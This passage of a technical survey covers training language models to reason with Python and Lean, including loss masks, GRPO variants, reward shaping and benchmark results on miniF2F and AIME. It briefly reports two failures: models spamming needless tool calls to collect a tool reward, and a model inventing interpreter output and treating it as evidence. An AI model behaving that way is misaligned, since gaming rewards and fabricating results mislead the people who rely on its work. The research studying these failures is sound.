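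Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B in three phases and tested it on miniF2F, with up to eight turns per problem. Before fine-tuning, the model solved 6%. After the first phase, which used the 120,000 whole proofs, it solved 38.9%, almost all on the first turn, and it did better with eight separate attempts than with eight turns of feedback. The second phase trained it to work from sketches and the third added the error corrections, after which it solved 50.4%. It solved 58.6% when the researchers showed it only the problem, its latest attempt and Lean's output, instead of the whole conversation.

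The like-for-like gain over whole-proof training is therefore 11.5 points, and the other 8.2 come from a shorter context. The third phase also repeated all the multi-turn data, so some of the improvement may come from longer training. But the final model fixed many more real compilation errors than earlier versions did, as the added examples were meant to teach it to do. With eight turns and the short context, it also solved more problems than any earlier version did in 32 independent attempts. With four separate eight-turn runs, it solved 68.9%.

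### The loss mask

Developers use a loss mask to exclude tool output from the training objective. For a trajectory with tokens x₁, x₂, and so on, training minimizes

L = − Σ m_k log π(x_k | x₁, …, x_{k−1})

Here π is the probability the model gives to token x_k after reading everything before it. The mask m_k is 1 for tokens the model should learn to produce and 0 for tool output. The table is a worked example with a ten-token trajectory. Its probabilities are invented, and the whole line of code counts as one token.

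| k | Token | Probability | −log π | m_k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Let's | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 2 | compute | 0.80 | 0.22 | 1 |
| 3 | opening code marker | 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 |
| 4 | `print(17*23)` | 0.40 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 5 | closing code marker | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 6 | opening output marker | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 7 | 391 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 8 | closing output marker | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 9 | Answer: | 0.80 | 0.22 | 1 |
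| 10 | 391 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 |

The loss is 2.26 with the mask and 5.36 without it, and more than half of the 5.36 comes from token 7. Training without the mask would push the model hardest to predict the product of 17 and 23 without calculating it, even though the interpreter is there to do the calculation. The mask changes only the loss, so the model still reads token 7 before it writes token 10 and can easily copy 391 into the answer.

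The usual argument for the mask is that a model trained to predict tool output will learn to invent it. This may not matter much in supervised training, because when a tool is connected, the software inserts the real output and the model has no opportunity to write its own.

The evidence on whether to mask tool output during supervised training is thin and mixed. Hwang and colleagues report no significant difference with and without the mask, and they trained on all tokens. Luo and colleagues found that adding a mask raised their model's score from 58.6% to 60.5% on the 2024 AIME and from 50.8% to 53.3% on the 2025 exam. These scores are averaged over 32 attempts, but each gain is still less than one question on a 30-question exam. The training data may also explain some of the disagreement. Luo and colleagues included crashed programs, so an unmasked model would have practised writing error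 messages, whereas Hwang and colleagues had removed every trajectory with an error. The mask adds almost no overhead, so it is a sensible default, but the success of supervised training doesn't seem to depend on it. Li, Tang and colleagues found it more important in reinforcement learning, where it made training much less likely to collapse.

### A recipe for models that already reason well

Invented tool output becomes a problem when a model trained with tools has to work without them. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* includes an attempt by such a model at a problem about sums of powers of two. With no interpreter available, the model writes a Python function, makes up the output and treats it as evidence. It does this for several cases, then writes more than 1,500 almost identical lines and reaches the 81,920-token limit without giving an answer.

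The recipe in that work is meant to add tool use to a thinking model without this damage, and it starts with the choice of teacher. GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.7 both scored 99.2% on the 2025 AIME with Python. GPT-OSS called Python on nearly every problem, in short snippets that reused earlier variables, while MiniMax called it on two thirds of the problems and wrote longer, self-contained programs. The researchers trained a separate 4-billion-parameter student on 16,000 trajectories from each teacher. The GPT-OSS student was more accurate. It made 29.3 calls and wrote about 37,000 tokens per attempt, while the MiniMax student made 1.2 calls and wrote 68,000 tokens. A small model can probably write short snippets more reliably than long programs.

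For the training examples, the researchers selected problems that the teacher solved much more often with Python than without, mixed in some text-only solutions, and then dropped trajectories longer than 16,000 tokens. The table gives the 4-billion-parameter student's accuracy after supervised training alone. The HMMT set has 30 problems from a student competition.

| Training examples | HMMT 2025, with Python | BeyondAIME, with Python | BeyondAIME, text only |
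|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 50.3% | 54.3% |
| Tool use, random problems | 69.6% | 52.3% | not given |
| Tool use, selected problems | 75.0% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
| Selected, plus text-only solutions | 78.3% | 53.0% | 49.0% |
| The same, without long trajectories | 82.5% | 53.3% | not given |

The clearest effect, shown in the last column, is that training only on tool use lowered the student's text-only score by 20 points, and 44% of its answers reached the length limit. Training on the text-only solutions recovered about three quarters of that loss. On HMMT, the first step raised the score by between three and four problems out of 30, and each later step by only one or two. The later steps made almost no difference on BeyondAIME with Python. None of these students did better on BeyondAIME with Python than the untrained model did without it.

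After reinforcement learning, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 71.3% on BeyondAIME with Python and 58.5% without, ahead of the original model in both modes. The 30-billion-parameter version reached 82.5%, compared with 80.0% for Nemotron-3-Nano, the best open model of similar size in the comparison. The recipe also raised GLM-4.7-Flash, which could already use tools, from 76.0% to 81.0%. Although all the training problems were mathematical, the 30-billion-parameter model also gained 11.7 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and 8.1 on FrontierScience, a set of scientific problems.

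### When accuracy falls first

Supervised training can lower a model's scores while teaching it the format. Hwang and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model averaged about 63% on five benchmarks when simply prompted to use Python, but 48.1% after supervised training. Reinforcement learning then added 29.9 points. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model fell from about 30% to 18.1% after supervised training, then rose to 42.8% after reinforcement learning. The researchers regard the drop as expected because the examples were meant to teach an unfamiliar way of working, in which the model writes one short plan and then only code.

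Li, Tang and colleagues found that supervised training did not make their smallest models worse, but improved them little. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. Training on 10,000 examples barely changed pass@k for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which suggests that the model could solve much the same problems as before. Reinforcement learning raised pass@k substantially.

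Supervised training can improve accuracy far more when the starting model has more to learn. Luo and colleagues began with models that had not been trained on long chains of thought, so their examples taught extended reasoning as well as tool use. As they increased the number of examples from 2,000 to 300,000, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 27.2% to 78.4%, before any reinforcement learning.

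The amount of training matters too, and pass@1 is a poor guide to when to stop. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* followed the 30-billion-parameter model through 16 epochs of training. At first the model called Python often but badly, with repeated checks and loops, and its accuracy fell. Then the calls became useful, and both pass@1 and pass@8 rose. Later it began to copy incidental features of the teacher's writing, such as its length. The researchers started reinforcement learning from the model after 1, 8 and 16 epochs. The run that started after 8 epochs succeeded and the other two collapsed, even though pass@1 was higher after 16 epochs than after 8. They therefore chose the stopping point by pass@k and the length of the model's responses.

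## Reinforcement learning with the tool in the loop

In reinforcement learning the model makes its own tool calls instead of copying examples, and training strengthens whatever tends to lead to correct answers.

Most systems use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, or a close variant of it. One round of training goes like this:

1. The model attempts each problem in a batch several times, often eight. Each attempt is a rollout.
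2. The software runs any tool calls in the rollout and inserts the real output.
3. A scoring rule gives each finished rollout a reward. The simplest is an outcome reward, such as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else.
4. The software compares each reward with the others for the same problem. The result is the rollout's advantage.
5. Training makes the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those in rollouts with a negative advantage less likely. The loss mask restricts this to tokens that the model wrote.

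### The advantage and the clipped objective

For a group of rollouts with rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, the advantage of rollout i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose that two rollouts out of eight are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct rollout gets 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Every token the model wrote in a rollout receives that same number.

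Rarer outcomes get advantages of larger magnitude. If only one of the eight rollouts is correct, it gets +2.65 and the others get −0.38 each. If seven are correct, they get +0.38 each and the one failure gets −2.65. Rewards of 1 and −1 would give the same advantages, because the formula normalizes the rewards.

The update also depends on a ratio ρ for each token. This is the probability the model now gives to the token, divided by the probability it gave when it wrote the rollout. Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleTIR*, write the quantity to maximize as the average, over all rollouts in the group, of

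(1 / Σ m_t) · Σ m_t · min(ρ_t A, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

Both sums run over the tokens t of a rollout, and m_t is the loss mask. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Every ratio is 1 at the first update. But generating rollouts takes a lot of compute, so developers usually make several updates from one batch (Xue and colleagues make four), and the ratios move away from 1 over successive updates.

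With ε = 0.2, the term for a token in a correct rollout grows until ρ reaches 1.2 and then stays at 1.2 × 1.73 = 2.08, so raising the token's probability further does not increase it. In a wrong rollout, the term stops changing once ρ falls below 0.8, but nothing limits it as ρ rises. If ρ reaches 10, for example, the minimum is the unclipped value, −5.8. This missing limit causes trouble when tools are involved.

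### Groups with nothing to compare

If all eight rollouts are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The group uses as much computing time as any other but does not change the model.

This is common when a problem is very easy or very hard for the model. A model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts will fail all eight attempts about two thirds of the time (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). Developers therefore choose problems to suit the model. In *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, Meituan's LongCat team (2026) limited reinforcement learning in Lean to problems that the model solved only some of the time. They set unsolved problems aside for later rounds, when a better model might solve them, and dropped problems that the model had solved every time in two consecutive rounds.

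### Why tool output destabilizes training

Xue and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with no cold start. Training was stable when the model wrote a single response with at most one piece of code. But when it could read the code's output and continue over several turns, the gradients (which set the size and direction of each update) repeatedly spiked and performance collapsed.

They trace this to the interpreter's output, which can look very different from the text the model learned from. The mask keeps that output out of the objective, but the model still has to continue from it. When the context is unfamiliar, the model becomes more erratic and picks very low-probability tokens. Those tokens go into the context for the next turn, making it even less familiar. In one rollout they plot, the model's own tokens are likely in turn 1, unlikely stretches appear in turns 2 and 3, and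 turn 4 is nonsense.

Unlikely tokens produce large gradients. For one token c, Xue and colleagues show that the size of the gradient (measured at the model's output scores) is proportional to

ρ · |A| · √(1 − 2P(c) + Σ P(j)²)

where P(c) is the probability of the token the model chose and the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. Imagine a vocabulary of two tokens with probabilities 0.95 and 0.05. If the model writes the likely one, the square root is 0.07. If it writes the unlikely one, the square root is 1.34, or 19 times as large. The ratio can make this much worse. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.001 when the model wrote it. If other updates from the same batch happen to lift that to 0.01, ρ is 10, and in a failed rollout nothing clips it.

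The collapse also distorts what the model learns about tools. If the model reasons well for three turns and fails in the fourth, all four turns get the same negative advantage. Training then discourages the three good turns too, and the model reverts to answering in a single turn.

### Filtering out void turns

Xue and colleagues' remedy is to remove the whole rollout from the update if it contains a void turn, in which the model produces neither a complete code block nor a final answer. Typical cases are half-finished code, repetition, or a response that stops early.

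They compared this with four alternatives. Because some runs were unstable, the table gives each run's best score within 1,000 updates, which if anything makes the runs that later collapsed look better. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems.

| Training method | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove rollouts with a void turn | 50.5% | 88.4% |
| No filter | 20.8% | 73.1% |
| Mask the least likely tokens | 23.3% | 72.8% |
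| Mask the tokens with the highest ratios | 26.3% | 75.0% |
| Stop at a void turn but keep the rollout | 26.1% | 77.3% |

A text-only model trained from the same starting point scored 22.1% on AIME 2024, so without the filter the interpreter did not help. Targeting the unlikely tokens directly did little, perhaps because it does not solve the credit-assignment problem and the thresholds are hard to set. The last row supports the credit-assignment explanation, since stopping the rollout early prevents the nonsense but still penalizes the good early turns.

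A void turn is only a symptom of drift, and Xue and colleagues say it may not be a useful sign of it in other kinds of tasks.

They also argue that skipping the cold start leaves the model freer to develop its own ways of working. They used another language model to classify correct responses, and found error correction in 38.0% of those from their 32-billion-parameter model, compared with 25.8% of those from ReTool, which had a cold start. Responses that build towards the answer over several programs made up 46.5%, compared with 18.9% for ReTool. But ReTool was more accurate, scoring 67.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 59.9%. ReTool also began from a model specialized in mathematics, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cold start.

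### A recipe of small changes

Bai, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, blame the same drift and add two further causes. One is a missed marker after the code, which leaves the rollout to continue without a result. The other is a fixed limit on calls, which they think leads the model to settle early on one narrow routine. Their recipe has six parts:

- The software runs code as soon as it detects a complete code block, by exact matching.
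- The loss mask excludes tool output.
- There is no entropy bonus, a common extra term that favours less predictable text. Extra randomness makes the noise from the tool worse.
- There is no penalty for moving away from the starting model.
- The upper clipping limit is higher than the lower one, so that unlikely but useful tokens have more room to grow.
- The limit on calls rises from two to four during training.

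The first three of Bai and colleagues' six changes are meant to keep training stable, and the other three are meant to keep the model exploring. They also used REINFORCE++, a related algorithm, instead of GRPO. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 42.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 37.9% for ToRL, which started from the same family of models. The two tied at 29.2% on AIME 2025. In the 2025 paper, they tested the six changes only together, so it is hard to tell which of them matter. They published the work at the AAAI conference in 2026 under the name ETIR.

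Their results matter for reward design because the share of code that ran without errors rose for about 100 updates and then fell steadily, while accuracy kept improving. After training, every program ran in 36.0% of the incorrect responses to AIME problems, while 39.4% of the correct responses contained at least one program that failed and returned an error message, which prompts the model to revisit its code.

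### When the sampling and training software disagree

Instability can also arise regardless of what the tool returns, because large projects use one program to generate rollouts quickly and another to update the model. The two should compute the same probabilities from the same parameters, but they do the arithmetic differently, so their results differ slightly.

The mismatch is worse in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many parts, because a tiny difference can change which parts are used. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* describes such a model, with 560 billion parameters, about 27 billion of them active at a time. Its rollouts are long, and generation continues while the model is being updated, so several older versions of the model may each generate part of a single rollout.

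The LongCat team therefore split the ratio ρ into two factors. The discrepancy compares the probabilities that the sampling and training software give a token with the same old parameters. The staleness compares the training software's probabilities under the new and old parameters, so it is the only factor that reflects what the model has learned. Suppose the sampling software gave a token a probability of 0.20, and the training software gives it 0.24 with the same parameters and 0.30 after some updates. The discrepancy is 0.24/0.20 = 1.2, the staleness is 0.30/0.24 = 1.25, and ρ is their product, 1.5.

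Their algorithm, Hierarchical Importance Sampling Policy Optimization (HisPO), uses the discrepancy d to decide what to leave out of the update. It applies two tests:

- The whole rollout counts only if |exp(mean of log d) − 1| < δ_seq, where the mean is over all its tokens.
- A token in a surviving rollout counts only if |d − 1| < δ_tok.

The first expression uses the geometric mean of the discrepancies because their product would make the test useless for long rollouts. If 1,000 tokens each have a discrepancy of 1.01, the product is about 21,000, while the geometric mean is 1.01. The geometric mean can hide large errors that cancel, such as equal numbers of tokens at 1.5 and 1/1.5, but the token test catches those.

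HisPO also sets an upper limit on ρ for tokens with a negative advantage, which standard clipping does not. The paper's main text includes no run without HisPO, so it's unclear how much HisPO contributed to the model's strong results. The failure of Xue and colleagues' high-ratio filter isn't much evidence against HisPO, because that filter used the full ratio between new and old models and didn't separately measure disagreement between programs.

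### Rewarding individual tactics

An outcome reward scores a rollout as a whole. If a proof has twenty tactics and the last is wrong, GRPO gives all twenty the same negative advantage. Working out which parts of an attempt led to its success or failure is called the credit assignment problem. Lean seems well suited to help with this problem because it reports where a proof fails.

Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, turned those reports into rewards. Their software splits a proof into tactics and finds the first one with an error. In a proof that Lean accepts, every tactic scores 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the faulty tactic and everything after it score −0.10. The later tactics get the lower score even if Lean reports no error in them, because they follow a faulty step.

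A tactic's own advantage is its score minus the group's mean outcome reward. The method adds this to the usual GRPO advantage, but only at the tactic's first token, which is normally its name (`intro`, `apply`, `have`) and so determines what kind of step comes next.

In a group with two correct proofs out of eight, the numbers are:

| Tactic | Score minus 0.25 | GRPO advantage | Total at the first token |
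|---|---|---|---|
| In a correct proof | +0.75 | +1.73 | +2.48 |
| In a failed proof, before the error | −0.30 | −0.58 | −0.88 |
| In a failed proof, from the error on | −0.35 | −0.58 | −0.93 |

Lean's check of individual tactics contributes only 0.05 here. Most of the added term puts more weight on the names of tactics, in the direction already set by the outcome. One of Kim and Yun's own tests suggests the same. When they gave sound and faulty tactics in failed proofs the same penalty, the score on miniF2F rose from 57.1% to 57.7% at 32 attempts per theorem and fell from 59.2% to 58.7% at 64. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate-level theorems, the equal penalty lowered the score by about a point.

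The method still provides a training signal when every proof in a group fails. The GRPO part is then zero, but each tactic scores −0.05 or −0.10, so training discourages the faulty tactics slightly more than the others.

Kim and Yun trained two 7-billion-parameter provers, STP-Lean and a version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, on 10,000 theorems, with a 15-second limit for each Lean check. The table gives the share of theorems solved in at least one of 64 attempts.

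| Reward | STP-Lean, miniF2F | STP-Lean, ProofNet | DeepSeek, miniF2F | DeepSeek, ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 56.7% | 19.1% | 57.2% | 17.7% |
| Outcome only | 57.9% | 19.0% | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Tactics only | 56.8% | 17.9% | 57.8% | 17.6% |
| Both | 59.2% | 19.0% | 57.8% | 18.5% |

The combination is never worse than the outcome reward alone, but its largest gain, 1.3 points for STP-Lean on miniF2F, is only about three theorems out of 244. Tactic rewards alone did poorly for STP-Lean, probably because a legal tactic doesn't always help finish the proof. Which tokens received the tactic's advantage mattered about as much as anything else. Spreading it over all the tactic's tokens lowered STP-Lean's score from 59.2% to 57.8%, and putting it on the last token lowered the score to 57.5%.

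The extra scoring adds almost no computing time, since Lean's report is already available. The bigger limitation is that these provers write bare Lean proofs with no long chain of thought. Stronger provers may write pages of ordinary language before and between their attempts, and Lean cannot check any of it. Ji and colleagues found no gain from structured rewards in Leanabell-Prover-V2, which reasons at length between calls to Lean. Kim and Yun leave open how to design detailed rewards for such reasoning.

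### Paying the model to call the tool

Many models call Python late, to check an answer they already have. In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) tried to encourage earlier calls in Qwen3-8B with a reward bonus, but the training reward soon collapsed. Correct rollouts received slightly more than 1 if they called Python earlier than the others in their group, and slightly less than 1 if they called it later.

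The problem comes from how GRPO rescales rewards. If all eight rollouts in a group are correct and there is no bonus, every advantage is zero. If the four rollouts that called Python early score 1.05 and the other four score 0.95, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Making the bonus smaller doesn't help, because scores of 1.001 and 0.999 also give +1 and −1. Half of the correct rollouts therefore get a larger penalty than the wrong rollouts got in the earlier example (−0.58), just for calling Python later than average.

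Lin and Xu's alternative, Advantage Shaping Policy Optimization (ASPO), leaves the reward alone. It first computes the ordinary advantage from correctness, A_correct, and then adjusts it for rollouts that are correct and contain code:

A = A_correct + clip(δ · (p − mean(p)) / mean(L), −k·A_correct, +k·A_correct)

Here p is the position of the rollout's first call and L is its length, and both means are over the correct rollouts that contain code. The coefficient δ is negative, so early calls raise the advantage, and k is below 1.

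In the group with two correct rollouts, A_correct is 1.73. Suppose one first calls Python at token 1,000 and the other at token 7,000, and their mean length is 8,000 tokens. With δ = −2, the adjustments are +0.75 and −0.75. With k = 0.7, the limit is 1.21, so neither adjustment is clipped, and the final advantages are both positive, at 2.48 and 0.98. In a group where every rollout is correct, A_correct and the limit are both zero, so there is no adjustment.

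Training was as stable with ASPO as without it. On AIME 2025, the first code call moved from about token 4,000 to token 1,000 on average, and the number of calls per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3. Lin and Xu inspected many responses by hand and found none that inserted pointless code early to earn the extra advantage. They had hoped that early calls would lead to better, more exploratory reasoning, but accuracy on the benchmark did not change.

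Models can also exploit a reward for using tools. In *CodeDance*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer questions about images by writing code that crops, measures or annotates them. They report that rewarding every successful call can lead to tool spamming, or needless calls on trivial problems. When they added the tool reward from an earlier system, DeepEyes, to a reward for correct and well-formatted answers, average accuracy over seven benchmarks fell from 66.8% to 65.6%.

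Their own reward for calls depends on how hard the problem is for the model. It multiplies the share of calls that succeed by a factor

d = σ(4 · (0.5 − μ)) − 0.2

where μ is the share of the group's rollouts that are correct and σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. The product is halved if the final answer is wrong. If every rollout fails, d is 0.68, so successful calls earn a good deal. If half succeed, d is 0.30. If all succeed, d is −0.08 and successful calls cost a little.

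Oddly, when d is negative, a rollout loses less if its calls fail than if they succeed. A separate penalty of 0.5 for each turn in which the code fails works against this. It is doubtful whether such a penalty would suit mathematics, since many of the correct responses in Bai and colleagues' work contained failed code.

### Rollout trees

A bonus for tool calls has no effect if the model never makes one. *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* reports that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, already trained to write long chains of thought, made no tool calls after ordinary reinforcement learning with a prompt about using Python.

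This method inserts tool calls into the rollouts. The model first writes two attempts at a problem. The software then looks for points where a clause has just ended and the model is most uncertain about the next token, leaving out the last fifth of each attempt, where the model is mostly writing up its answer. It randomly pairs one of the six most uncertain points with a hint about using Python from a list, favouring hints to which the model assigns a higher probability at that point. Two new branches start there, each with the hint, some code and the interpreter's real output. After three rounds, the tree has eight complete attempts, many of which share their opening.

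The shared openings make finer credit possible. Each segment s of the tree has a value r(s), the share of the complete attempts passing through it that reach the right answer. Its advantage is

A(s) = (r(s) − r(root)) + (r(s) − r(parent))

The first part compares the segment with the whole tree and the second with the segment it branches from.

Suppose three of the eight attempts succeed, so the root's value is 0.375. One of the original attempts is wrong, and the software forks it halfway. Both new branches use Python and get the right answer. The shared first half leads to a correct answer in two of three cases, so its value is 0.667 and its advantage is 0.292 + 0.292 = +0.58. Each Python branch gets 0.625 + 0.333 = +0.96, and the original second half gets −0.375 − 0.667 = −1.04. Ordinary GRPO would give the whole original attempt, including its good first half, the same negative advantage.

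The researchers trained on 2,795 hard problems and limited responses to 16,384 tokens. They used the trees only in training. Afterwards, the model called Python without hints, about 11 times per problem on AIME 2024.

| Training of the 4-billion-parameter model | AIME 2024, one attempt | AIME 2024, eight attempts | AIME 2025, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.2% | 71.9% | 46.4% |
| Text only | 69.2% | 85.7% | 61.5% |
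| Python prompt (no calls resulted) | 71.3% | 82.1% | 61.3% |
| Incentive for early code | 70.6% | 87.6% | 63.9% |
| Rollout trees | 73.5% | 91.4% | 65.6% |

Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning itself. With a single attempt, rollout trees beat the best other method by 2.2 points on AIME 2024 and 1.7 on AIME 2025, both gaps of less than one question. The advantage is clearer with eight attempts. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the model scored 66.0% before training and 66.7% after.

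### Separating the call from the execution

In all the systems so far, the software runs every block of code as soon as the model writes it. Even when a block only defines a function for later, the software interrupts the model to return an empty result, because the block prints nothing.

*Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) lets the model decide when to run its code. The model can define a function, go on reasoning in words, write a second block that uses the function, and then emit a special token. The software then joins all the code it has not yet run and executes it. The researchers compared 768 responses from models trained with this method and with immediate execution. An unexpected return from the interpreter disrupted 5.0% of responses when the software ran code immediately and 0.7% when the model chose when to run it. The models that chose when to run code also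 used it more for intermediate steps and less for checking answers they already had.

They tested immediate and deferred execution with several training algorithms and three sizes of Qwen3. The table gives average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks, with immediate execution first. Dr. GRPO and DAPO are variants of GRPO.

| Training algorithm | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
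|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleTIR | 41.9% → 44.6% | 59.8% → 61.6% | 62.0% → 63.8% |
| Dr. GRPO | 44.6% → 44.8% | 60.7% → 61.5% | 62.5% → 63.4% |
| DAPO | 44.8% → 41.6% | 61.4% → 60.9% | 60.5% → 63.4% |
| IH-GRPO (deferred only) | 46.6% | 63.8% | 66.3% |

Deferring execution helped in seven of the nine comparisons and hurt in two, both with DAPO.

The last row adds a new term to the objective because learning when to run code disturbs what the model has learned about writing. A language model's token probabilities sum to one, so when training makes the "run now" token more likely, every ordinary token becomes less likely. A separate controller for the decision would avoid this, but it adds computing time, and the one that Wang and colleagues tried did worse than their final method at every size.

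IH-GRPO keeps a single model and tries to cancel the side effect. Let Z be the sum of exp(score) over all ordinary tokens, where the scores are the model's raw outputs, and let γ be the probability that the next token is an ordinary one. The correction is γ log Z when the model chose to run its code and (γ − 1) log Z when it wrote an ordinary token. Training treats γ as a constant and multiplies the correction by the token's usual GRPO term. If the model runs its code in a successful rollout, ordinary GRPO lowers each ordinary token's score in proportion to its probability, and the correction raises it by the same amount, so only the score of the "run now" token changes.

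That cancellation is exact only if the correction has a weight of 1. The weights that worked best were 0.001 for the two smaller models and 0.01 for the largest, so the term cancels at most about 1% of the side effect. IH-GRPO still beats SimpleTIR with deferred execution, which is the same method without this term, by 2.0 to 2.5 points at every model size. These results are better evidence that the term helps than they are for the proposed explanation of why it helps.

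All three models ran in a mode without a long chain of thought, and the largest had 8 billion parameters. A model that reasons for tens of thousands of tokens might benefit more from choosing when to pause for a tool's result, but Wang and colleagues did not test one.

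## Models trained to reason with Lean

*NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) calls a prover execution-guided if it reads Lean's output after each proof step, and execution-agnostic if Lean checks only the final result. An execution-agnostic prover needs no special software during the proof, so any new language model can serve as one, and these provers improved quickly as language models did. In 2025 developers began to train models that read Lean's output in the middle of a long chain of thought.

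### Lean code that nothing runs

*Kimina-Prover Preview* (2025) describes a model from just before this change. The research group Numina and the company Moonshot AI trained it from the general model Qwen2.5-72B by reinforcement learning. Its chain of thought alternates between ordinary language and snippets of Lean, and ends with a complete proof.

No software runs the snippets, although they look like tool calls. According to *Kimina-Prover*, the abstract of a talk at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, the model writes full proofs without feedback from Lean. The model can find a mistake in a snippet only by rereading its own text.

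Kimina-Prover was the first model to prove more than 80% of miniF2F, but its score of 80.7% required 8,192 attempts per theorem. A 7-billion-parameter version, trained to imitate the large one, solved 63.1% with 32 attempts, 67.2% with 128 and 70.8% with 1,024. Multiplying the attempts by 32 solved only about 19 more of the 244 theorems. The Chinese company StepFun interprets similar figures from other provers as a sign that they keep failing in the same ways, whereas a person who reads Lean's messages can fix an error in far fewer tries.

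### What the benchmarks contain

| Benchmark | Problems | Content |
|---|---|---|
| miniF2F (test half) | 244 | Olympiad problems and exercises from school and undergraduate courses |
| ProofNet (test part) | 186 | Theorems from undergraduate textbooks in pure mathematics |
| ProverBench | 325 | Recent AIME problems and examples from textbooks and tutorials |
| PutnamBench | 660 | Problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition, from 1962 to 2024 |
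| FATE-H | 100 | Algebra at the level of honours or graduate exams |
| FATE-X | 100 | Algebra at the level of PhD qualifying exams or beyond |

The best provers now solve nearly all of miniF2F, so the harder sets are more informative about them.

These scores are not comparable with scores on ordinary competition questions, because the Lean statement often contains the answer. For example, the prover may have to show that y = 10 when a contestant would have to find y. PutnamBench has a harder version of 340 of its problems that leaves out the answer. In *Discover and Prove*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-120B solve each problem in words and write its answer into the Lean statement, which a separate prover, Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, then tried to prove. The system solved 19 of the harder problems. Language models found more than 80% of the answers, but formal provers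 completed less than 10% of the proofs, so finding the answer was not the main obstacle.

### One chance to read the error

Ji and colleagues built Leanabell-Prover-V2 from two existing provers with 7 billion parameters, the small Kimina model and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B. Neither could use Lean's output while reasoning. The researchers collected failed proofs, asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rewrite them with Lean's errors in view, and kept the rewrites that Lean accepted. They then made four kinds of cold-start example:

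| First proof | The model reads | The model learns to write | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | The statement | The reasoning, the failed proof and its correction | About 2,000 |
| Failed | The statement, the reasoning and the failed proof | The correction | About 2,000 |
| Correct | The statement | The reasoning and the proof | About 2,000 |
| Correct | The statement and the reasoning | The proof | About 1,000 |

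Without the examples of correct first proofs, the model might have learned to start every attempt with a mistake.

For reinforcement learning, Ji and colleagues chose statements that the model proved in one to four of eight attempts. This gave them 3,800 statements for the Kimina model but only 1,700 for the stronger DeepSeek model. They sampled 24 rollouts per statement, and the model could revise its proof once per rollout. The main reward depended on whether the proof compiled, and a smaller reward depended on correct formatting. After brief training, the model called Lean on almost every problem.

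The table gives scores on miniF2F. "Ordinary training" uses the same algorithm and reward but gives the model no feedback from Lean while it writes.

| Version | Attempts | From Kimina | From DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 32 | 63.1% | 75.6% |
| Ordinary training | 32 | 65.5% | 75.6% |
| Trained with feedback, first proof only | 32 | 64.7% | 75.4% |
| Trained with feedback, one revision | 32 | 68.4% | 76.6% |
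| Starting model | 128 | 67.2% | 76.2% |
| Trained with feedback, one revision | 128 | 70.4% | 78.2% |

At 128 attempts, the gains over the starting models are 3.2 and 2.0 points. All of the advantage over ordinary training comes from the revision, since the first proofs are slightly worse. The attempt counts exclude revisions, so 32 attempts can mean 64 proofs.

Revising a proof after reading the error message seems to help more than making another independent attempt. For the untrained Kimina model, going from 32 to 128 attempts added 4.1 points, or about 2 for each doubling, while the revision added 3.7. For DeepSeek, each doubling added about 0.3 points and the revision added about 1.2. However, this estimate compares models at different stages of training.

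Further revisions helped little. With three, the Kimina-based model reached 69.2%, and the DeepSeek-based model did not improve. On other benchmarks, at 128 attempts, the Kimina-based model rose from 11.8% to 18.2% on ProofNet and from 34.8% to 42.9% on ProverBench. The DeepSeek-based model fell from 25.4% to 25.2% on ProofNet and from 50.8% to 48.7% on ProverBench. Ji and colleagues suggest that a strong starting model leaves too few problems of suitable difficulty to learn from.

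### Letting the model decide when to stop

StepFun-Prover Preview is a 2025 system with versions of 7 and 32 billion parameters. It can call Lean and revise its proof any number of times until it outputs a final proof or reaches a limit of 20,480 tokens, which includes Lean's output.

StepFun began with supervised training on an open collection of statements and proofs. For the cold start that followed, it used about 8,000 trajectories in which Claude Sonnet 4 worked with Lean over several turns. It also used single-turn solutions from Kimina-Prover-72B, after deleting the Lean snippets in the middle of the reasoning.

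The resulting model could call Lean but had trouble combining the Claude and Kimina styles. The developers therefore gave it incorrect Kimina solutions to repair, asking it to keep any valid reasoning. They then trained the original model on only these repaired solutions.

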